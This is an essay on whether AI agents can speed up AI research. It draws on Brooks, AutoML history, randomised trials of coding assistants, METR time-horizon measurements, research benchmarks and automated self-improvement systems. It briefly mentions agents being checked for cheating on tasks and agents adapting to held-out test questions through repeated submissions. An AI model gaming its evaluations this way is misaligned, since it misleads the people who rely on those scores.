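Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. The essential difficulty is working out what the program should do and how its parts fit together. The accidental (meaning incidental) difficulty is expressing that design in a programming language and getting it to run on a particular machine. For example, when a chip fails during a training run, someone has to decide whether the program should repeat the last batch of data or skip it. That question is the same in every programming language, so it is essential, while writing the answer in Python is accidental.

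Brooks argued that past tools had removed accidental difficulties, leaving less and less to remove. Eliminating all the remaining accidental work would not make programmers ten times as productive unless it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He believed that conceptual work already took most of the time. If so, a tool that only writes code could not even double productivity, however fast it was. Dan Luu's *Against essential and accidental complexity* identifies this as an Amdahl's law argument, but rejects the division between essential and accidental complexity that it depends on.

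Brooks applied the argument to AI as well. People had been predicting "automatic programming" for almost forty years. He quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who thought the phrase had only ever meant programming in a higher-level language than the one programmers already had. Brooks allowed some exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines. These worked because a few parameters described the problem, many methods for solving it already existed, and explicit rules determined which to choose.

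People still make Brooks's case. *After forty years still no silver bullet* (2026) repeats that coding isn't the hardest part of making software. O'Reilly's *The mythical agent month* calls coding agents probably the most powerful tool ever created against accidental complexity, but that claim doesn't extend to essential complexity.

Brooks's argument has a weakness as a guide to AI, and it appears in his own essay. He recommended building rapid prototypes because clients can't say exactly what they want until they have tried something. A tool that writes code with very little human effort can build prototypes the same way, so it also helps with the essential difficulty of deciding what to build. With such a tool, a researcher who can't decide between three designs can have all three built by the afternoon.

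He also advised companies to find and train great designers. His limit therefore applies to tools that leave the designing to people, not to what a company could achieve with many more good designers. If AI could design software well, it would be more like a new supply of designers than a better programming language.

### Automated machine learning

The closest precedent is automated machine learning, or AutoML, because it automated part of AI research itself. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) defines AutoML as automating every step of building a machine-learning system, from cleaning the data to choosing the design. Neural architecture search is the part that chooses the network's design. Researchers had tried it since the 1980s, but it became popular after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*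 (2016).

Le and Zoph (2017) announced their method in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*. They explained that a typical ten-layer network has about ten billion possible designs, far too many for experts to explore by hand. A neural network called the controller proposes a design for another network. The system trains a network of that design and tests it on examples not used in training. The score serves as the controller's reward, so the controller gradually learns to propose better designs.

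Google's leaders had high hopes for AutoML. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017), Jeff Dean, then head of the Google Brain research group, asked, "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in the magazine's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* that AutoML "could accelerate the whole field". He hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be designing networks for their own needs.

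The first obstacle was computing power. Zoph and Le's system trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 chips, to find a good design for one small set of images. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that this took so much computing power that it was impractical to think of replacing experts, even partially. The amount needed soon fell. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noted that the first methods had needed thousands of chip-days, while newer ones reused the same trained parameters across many designs. With the newer methods, a whole search took about as much computation as training a single network.

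Searches that needed less computing power produced good networks but still didn't transform the field. In *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) moved from small academic datasets to much larger ones, and White and colleagues report that the method has beaten the best human designs on many tasks. But people had first defined which designs the system could consider, usually basing them on networks that already worked well. A narrow set of options left little room for new ideas, but widening it made the search very slow.

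Li and Talwalkar showed that sophisticated search methods sometimes added little over random choice. They picked designs at random from the permitted set and stopped training the unpromising ones early. On a standard image test, this gave an error rate of 2.85%, against the 2.89% published for ENAS, a leading search method. On a language test, the two were almost identical. DARTS, one of the best methods, still did better than random choice, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers introducing new methods provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

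People came up with the most important new design of the period, the Transformer, in 2017. Later automated searches often took it as given and adjusted features such as the number of layers. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls the "immense hype" around AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says it never changed his job. The part that lasted was mostly the automatic tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the network. Brooks allowed for this sort of exception, where there are a few parameters and the options are well understood.

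### AutoML again, or something stronger

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%. Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

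Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested that claim on Karpathy's own task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one chip and repeated the test three times. The score is a form of held-out loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 |
| Agent choosing 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
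| Random choice of the same settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard tuning program | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of another tuning program and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

An agent restricted to the old AutoML task did worse than chance. When agents could rewrite the code, the better one roughly matched the best conventional tuner. The gap between them was far smaller than the variation between runs. Karpathy called architecture search "totally useless", but that description would be hard to defend for conventional tuning, since the agent didn't beat it.

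However, the task suited the tuners because it had a single score, five-minute experiments and a short list of settings that mattered. TPE can tune only the same 14 settings unless someone rewrites it, but the agent that edited code improved when Ferreira and colleagues gave it a stronger model, Opus 4.6, and developers have released much stronger models since. A stronger model didn't always help, though, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the much smaller Qwen model.

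### What would set AI agents apart

If AI agents automate only a fixed share of AI research, they are like earlier programming tools. The work left to people soon takes up most of the time, as it did with AutoML. Agents differ from earlier tools if the share they automate keeps growing until it includes debugging, design and the choice of experiments. By Amdahl's law, each halving of the share left to people doubles the maximum possible speed-up.

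In a sense, the automated share of the work has always been growing, which is why Karpathy could draw a continuum. But people had to invent a separate tool for each new part, and the important tools arrived years apart. A single new AI model can take over several parts at once, and agents now help build the next model. The table gives possible ways to distinguish the two cases.

| Part of the work | Agents as an ordinary tool | Agents as something more |
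|---|---|---|
| Debugging | They fix errors that stop the program | They also notice errors that only make the results slightly wrong |
| Design | They fill in a structure that people chose | They choose a structure for an unfamiliar problem and keep it coherent |
| Choice of experiments | They try variations to improve one score | They decide what is worth studying and which scores to trust |

The share of work that is automated has grown quickly so far. Anthropic says its staff were copying short snippets out of chatbots in 2023, and by 2025 were using agents that could write whole files. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) describes a similar change in machine learning, where for decades automatic improvement mostly meant adjusting a model's parameters while people set the data, the design and the code. Now all of these can be improved automatically.

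In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said that agents had been little help with nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot. They kept misunderstanding his unusual code and trying to replace his custom routines with standard ones. Five months later, an agent was finding improvements to training code from the same project.

Debugging has changed too. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* quotes the AI researcher Yi Tay as saying in December 2025 that when a training job hit a bug, he would paste it into a coding agent almost without looking, then relaunch the job. This applies to bugs that visibly disrupt a job. A mistake that lets a run finish but makes the model slightly worse is harder to catch and can waste far more compute.

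The evidence on whether AI can design software is mixed. In an article for his company, Modular, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed a C compiler that Claude had written. He found that the AI had kept the architecture consistent throughout the system, which goes well beyond writing individual functions. But the architecture resembled LLVM's, as he expected of a model trained on decades of compiler engineering. He concluded that design and stewardship now matter more because AI is automating implementation.

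The choice of experiments is the least settled part of this comparison. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning (2026)* argues that agents which only adjust numbers within a fixed design would offer little beyond the classical tools. Lambert accepts that agents will soon do more than that, taking over minor experiments as well as engineering, but he still expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He argues that improving one score is a different skill from balancing many, and that the best researchers are valuable because they make many ideas work together. He also doubts that many people could think of 300 to 400 useful tasks for agents every day, and expects AI models to have the same difficulty.

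Patel disagrees, arguing that a true replacement for a human worker, unlike today's coding agents, would differ from every earlier tool because it would be "labor itself". Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over calculations that people had been paid to do. But people still decided what to calculate, so by the test above computers were a tool, while Patel's replacement worker would not be.

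Karpathy has since changed his view, at least partly. In early 2026, in a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that programming had changed within two months rather than gradually as usual, because coding agents "basically didn't work" before December. This sudden change differs from the smooth continuum he had described a few months earlier, but he was writing about programming, and the post doesn't withdraw his forecast of 2% growth.

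## Randomised trials of AI coding assistants

Whether coding agents are more than an ordinary tool depends partly on how much faster people work with them. Comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't can't establish this, because keen early adopters might have got more done even without it. A randomised trial assigns AI access at random, by person or by task, so a clear difference in the results is probably due to the AI.

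Most of these trials report how much AI changes the time a task takes. Uplift is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so a 20% cut in time is an uplift of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The uplifts below are for coding alone, not for all research labour.

### Early trials

In mid-2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, paid 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server. A random 45 of them could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. The task was complete when the server passed twelve automatic tests, and faster programmers earned more. Among the 35 in each group who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is a 56% cut, or an uplift of about 2.3, although with so few people the true cut could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%.

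A small, self-contained server is a nearly ideal task for a language model. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task of the kind done at large companies. Google's AI features cut the time they took by about 21%, an uplift of 1.3.

Other trials followed people through their ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues, combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, each of which gave Copilot to a random subset of its developers before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, and that less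 experienced developers gained more.

### METR's 2025 trial

A count of completed tasks can rise just because people split the same work into smaller pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that avoided this problem and used real work. The 16 developers in the trial had spent an average of five years on the open-source projects they were assigned to. These projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code.

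Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, access to AI couldn't affect what counted as a task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded how long each took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

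Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, an uplift of 0.84. The plausible range was 2% to 39% longer, so the trial was too small to measure the slowdown precisely.

Nearly everyone had expected the opposite:

| Who estimated | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
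| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how much AI would help, and months of using it hardly changed their minds.

They believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Peng and colleagues' participants had made the opposite mistake, guessing a gain of 35% on a task where Copilot cut the time by 56%. So there's no fixed discount to apply to people's reports about their own productivity. An error of 1.5 times is enough to make a slowdown feel like a gain, but it would explain only a small part of the roughly tenfold uplifts that some AI company staff now report. (Nobody has tested whether the error stays that small when people use much more powerful tools.)

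Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Inexperience with Cursor is a less convincing explanation, since developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others.

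METR also ran an AI agent by itself on a few of the same tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. This helps explain how models could do well on coding benchmarks and still slow these developers down. The benchmarks mostly checked whether code worked, while the projects also needed documentation, thorough tests and a consistent style.

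### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code were becoming popular. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less.

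| Trial | Participants | Change in time with AI | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | −56% | 2.3 |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | −21% | 1.3 |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | +19% | 0.84 |
| METR follow-up, returning | 10 of the same developers | −18% | 1.2 |
| METR follow-up, new | 47 open-source developers | −4% | 1.04 |

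Neither result in the follow-up rules out a slight slowdown. The range is 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR (2026) nevertheless thinks both estimates are probably too low, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

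An invented example shows how large the error could be. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial would measure an uplift of 1.04. But all ten tasks would take about 70 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.4.

The tasks that developers did submit show some sign of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Both estimates are modest, but no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers held back.

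METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but calls this kind of trial "now unreliable". Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, summarise the result as an uplift factor of 1.04 to 1.2, and one of them treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Treating it that way is reasonable only if the tasks missing from the trial affect the estimate more than statistical noise does.

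Even a 1.2x speedup in coding would have made AI progress only about 2% faster, if coding is half of a researcher's job, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and half of AI progress comes from algorithms.

METR is considering several other designs. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but those who depend most on AI would be even less likely to sign up.

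### Trials of agents in 2026

The largest recent trial of agents involved social scientists, whose work, like AI research, mixes coding with choosing questions and interpreting results. Anthropic gave 400 researchers two months of free access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). Those with access started 14% more projects. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that they submitted or posted 3.5% more papers than the 560 controls, with a range from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more. Automated grading showed no difference in quality.

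This is what one would expect if agents speed up the coding in a paper but not the rest of the work. However, six months is a short time to finish a paper, so some of the extra projects may still lead to publications. The two groups also didn't differ much in their use of AI. Among the researchers with free access, 42% used it for data analysis, compared with 35% of the controls. The trial therefore measured the effect of being offered Claude Code, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it heavily.

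Two smaller trials tested whether people understand code that AI has written for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students programmed a variation on tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their programs without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better than the chatbot users overall, and worse than chatbot users whose first version had been equally good. The experiment used GPT-4.1, an old model by then, though the loss of understanding may not depend much on how good the model is.

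Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a similar loss among 52 developers, except when they used AI for explanations instead of delegating the work. In AI research, this loss could cause problems well after the code is finished, because a researcher who doesn't know how an experiment works is less likely to notice that a promising result comes from a bug.

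### What a trial can and can't measure

Anthropic's social science trial also shows why random assignment matters. It separately followed 248 researchers who had already adopted coding agents, and they posted 27% more papers than the others, according to Faisal. A study without random assignment might have attributed the whole difference to the agents. The agents may have caused some of it, since the early adopters had probably used them for longer and more intensively, but the comparison can't show how much.

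Timing single tasks works poorly when one developer runs several agents at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three hours with an agent, but the developer can supervise three agents together. Each task takes 50% longer, yet the developer finishes three tasks in three hours instead of six. In METR's follow-up, some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran.

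Trials that start from a list of planned work also miss the value of work people would never have attempted without AI. For example, a researcher may build an extra tool for inspecting data because it now takes ten minutes. Such work is usually worth less than the time it would have taken by hand, since otherwise the researcher would have planned to do it anyway. Counting the extra code would therefore exaggerate the gain.

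None of these trials measured how much AI speeds up the development of frontier models. The one at Google tested the company's internal tools of summer 2024 on a single assigned task. Staff who build frontier models today can use unreleased models and have colleagues who know how to use them well. Kwa's estimate that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive doesn't contradict METR's trials, because it concerns different people using newer systems and is based on how much code they produced. But unlike the trials, it has no control group.

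The speed of individuals does not show how fast a whole organisation moves. Two studies without random assignment suggest that much of the individual gain is lost before it reaches the organisation's output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools and found that agents raised coding productivity but slowed code review, with more changes sent back for revision. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so people remain a serious bottleneck. If the same figure applied within a researcher's job, making half of the job ten times as fast would roughly double productivity. At the elasticity of 1 that Kwa used, productivity would be 3.2 times as high.

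Studies also measure different things, which makes their results hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, but a single study typically used only five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't yet support a simple answer for all settings.

### The 2025 result in late 2026

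The 19% slowdown is an outdated estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. The developers used early-2025 models and rejected most of their suggestions, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that more reliable systems could speed up the same people on the same projects. The ten developers who returned went from an apparent slowdown to an apparent gain within about a year, though ten is too few to measure the change well. Citing the slowdown as evidence that AI can't be accelerating research means relying on results from systems that AI companies replaced long ago.

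The gap between how much developers think AI speeds them up and how much it measurably does is a much less dated finding, because it depends on people as well as on the models. Better agents may even make it harder for developers to judge their own uplift, since someone who hasn't done a task by hand for a year has little to compare with. METR also found that experts gain least on code they know thoroughly, which probably still applies. At an AI company, an engineer maintaining a large training system is in much the same position as METR's developers, while a researcher writing a new experiment from scratch has more to gain.

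## Tests of AI agents on research and engineering tasks

Tests of AI agents measure what AI can do without human help. For predicting whether AI will soon do enough of the tasks in AI research, they are more direct evidence than trials of coding assistants, which measure how much faster people work with AI. Tests of agents are also easier to repeat, so testers can give each new model the same tasks and plot the trend.

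### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend is in METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to compare very weak and very strong models on one scale. The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, described in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), takes about 30 hours and is to fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

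METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff check suspicious ones for cheating.
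3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

If t is the length of the task and h is the horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. In METR's original results, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%, which implies a b of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

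The horizon measures difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for 12 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From seven months to four

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
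| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested many of the models. The new estimate of the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, a little over four months, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

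METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

Some of the change from seven months to four came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

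The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so this unevenness could account for some of the faster growth in that period.

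It can't account for the rise in the time horizon over the following year, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is very wide, but even its lower end, 5 hours, implies that the horizon doubled about every five months.

Uncertainty about how long people take also matters less for the trend than for the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times and for people who failed. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The check couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend too.

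*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth largely to companies using much more compute for reinforcement learning, and argued that they could not keep multiplying that amount once it made up a sizeable part of their total compute. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

### Running out of hard tasks

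To fit the curve, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could no longer tell where the model's limit was, and its estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

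Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR reported that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. The tasks that METR added in November have estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is therefore rough, but it is still good evidence that the trend did not stop at 16 hours.

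### Earlier benchmarks of AI research

METR's RE-Bench (2024) consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a kernel faster. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high. The experts gained more from extra time, which is one reason METR became interested in longer tasks. METR now uses RE-Bench as part of its time-horizon test.

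OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tests AI agents on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. At first, the best agent scored well enough for a medal in 17% of them. By early 2026, the best agents did so in more than half.

Two other benchmarks tested whether agents could reproduce published research. In CORE-Bench, the agent is given a paper's code and data and has to get the code running and confirm the results. Anthropic reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) was much harder, because the agent had to write the code for 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent initially scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model.

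These benchmarks become outdated quickly, and agents can now do most of what they were meant to test. But reproducing a paper or entering a Kaggle competition doesn't test whether an agent can choose what to work on, because someone has already shown that the paper's idea works or decided that the competition's question is worth asking.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

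This is superhuman performance on the kind of engineering that AI companies do all the time. But Mythos Preview didn't necessarily do 13 times as much work as the researcher, because speed-ups multiply. A 4-fold speed-up is two doublings, and a 52-fold speed-up is a little under six. The comparison also doesn't show how far the researcher would get in a week.

The bigger limit is that the starting code had a lot of room for improvement. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has done similar work on code that experts had already tuned. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It sped up an important kernel used in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time.

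AlphaEvolve took days to find a 1% saving on a very large training run, work that had taken experts weeks. Such a saving is worth a lot of money, but a company would need dozens like it to match even a few months of ordinary algorithmic progress. So although the 52-fold figure is a good measure of Claude's skill, it is a poor guide to how much faster Anthropic's own training could become.

### Running a whole project

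Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment went further by letting the agents choose their own methods. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23%.

Anthropic chose two small open models for the experiment, with about half a billion and four billion parameters. The models had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred, and whether mathematical answers and code were correct. Anthropic scored them on questions kept out of training, including some from different datasets, so the agents couldn't score well just by memorising the training examples.

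Separate test questions give less protection when agents can submit as often as they like, as these agents could. An agent that keeps whatever raises its score will gradually adapt to those questions, even if it never sees the answers. This may be one reason the method Anthropic tried in its production system made no measurable difference. Another possible reason is that the models there were much larger.

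An agent built by the start-up Weco did better at producing work that other people could use. OpenAI ran a public contest called Parameter Golf, in which entrants trained the best language model they could within tight limits on size and computation. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for AI developers, the contest had about 1,000 participants, and reviewers accepted 47 entries as new records. Weco's agent produced seven of them. Other engineers could inspect its entries and build on them, so these records are better evidence of useful research than a private score. But the contest had a fixed goal, and its models were tiny compared with frontier ones.

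### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI tests how much its models can speed up AI research and assigns each model a level. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it lets OpenAI make a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

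OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated Astra "High" for self-improvement and Sol below that level. Astra was the first model rated "High" in this category that OpenAI released to the public, so an unreleased model may have reached the threshold earlier.

Under the 2025 definitions, the rating supports the modest reading of premise 2, in which AI does much of the engineering and people choose the direction. But the two levels differ greatly. A laboratory could give every researcher an excellent assistant and still speed up its progress by much less than a factor of five, because the assistants would all need chips for their experiments.

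### From a test score to a useful colleague

Nearly all of these tests have a fixed goal and an automatic score. That makes them cheap to run and their results easy to compare, but it also lets AI companies train agents on thousands of similar tasks, so the agents' scores may rise faster than their usefulness.

The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic checks. In January 2026, METR noted that none of its tasks involve working with other people, although most projects that take months do. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from OpenAI employees than on METR's original set, and that METR's new tasks requiring judgment are harder for models than coding.

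Comparisons with people can also overstate AI's abilities. METR's contractors are skilled, but they start each task with little background on the project. When METR gave contractors some jobs that its own staff had already done, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A model with a one-hour horizon might therefore manage only tasks that someone familiar with the project does in 3 to 12 minutes. The difference probably shrinks for longer tasks, since a person on a month-long project has time to learn the background.

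Retrying a task helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to check the results, it would complete only about two-thirds of these tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time.

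An agent with a mediocre test score could still be very useful in practice. An agent that does nine-tenths of the work and then gets stuck fails the test, but in a laboratory a researcher might notice the problem and fix it in five minutes. Companies can also give agents only the tasks they do well, run many at once and use models they haven't released.

These errors matter more for some kinds of work than for others. Tests of kernel optimisation are nearly identical to the job, so a high score should translate into real savings. But tests leave out much of what makes it difficult for a researcher to work out why a new training method fails only in large models.

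### Getting better at getting better

AlphaEvolve helped cut the training time of the Gemini models it runs on by 1%. In a loose sense it improved itself, but sustained acceleration would require each improvement to help it find the next one, and a 1% saving does almost nothing toward that.

Weco's AIDE² was a more direct attempt at this. Weco's original agent, AIDE, builds machine-learning programs by branching from promising versions and testing the results. According to AI Engineer, AIDE² uses an outer agent to rewrite an inner research agent, keeping the changes that score better within a fixed budget. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that the system ran by itself for eight days. In 100 steps, it rejected about 90% of its changes, found seven better agents, and eventually beat a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

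This is an impressive result for automated engineering, but AIDE² rewrote only the program around a language model, so its potential gains depended on how much the existing model could do with better instructions and tools. Improving the inner agent also doesn't automatically make the outer agent better at rewriting. That would require the improved agent to take over the outer agent's job and do it better.

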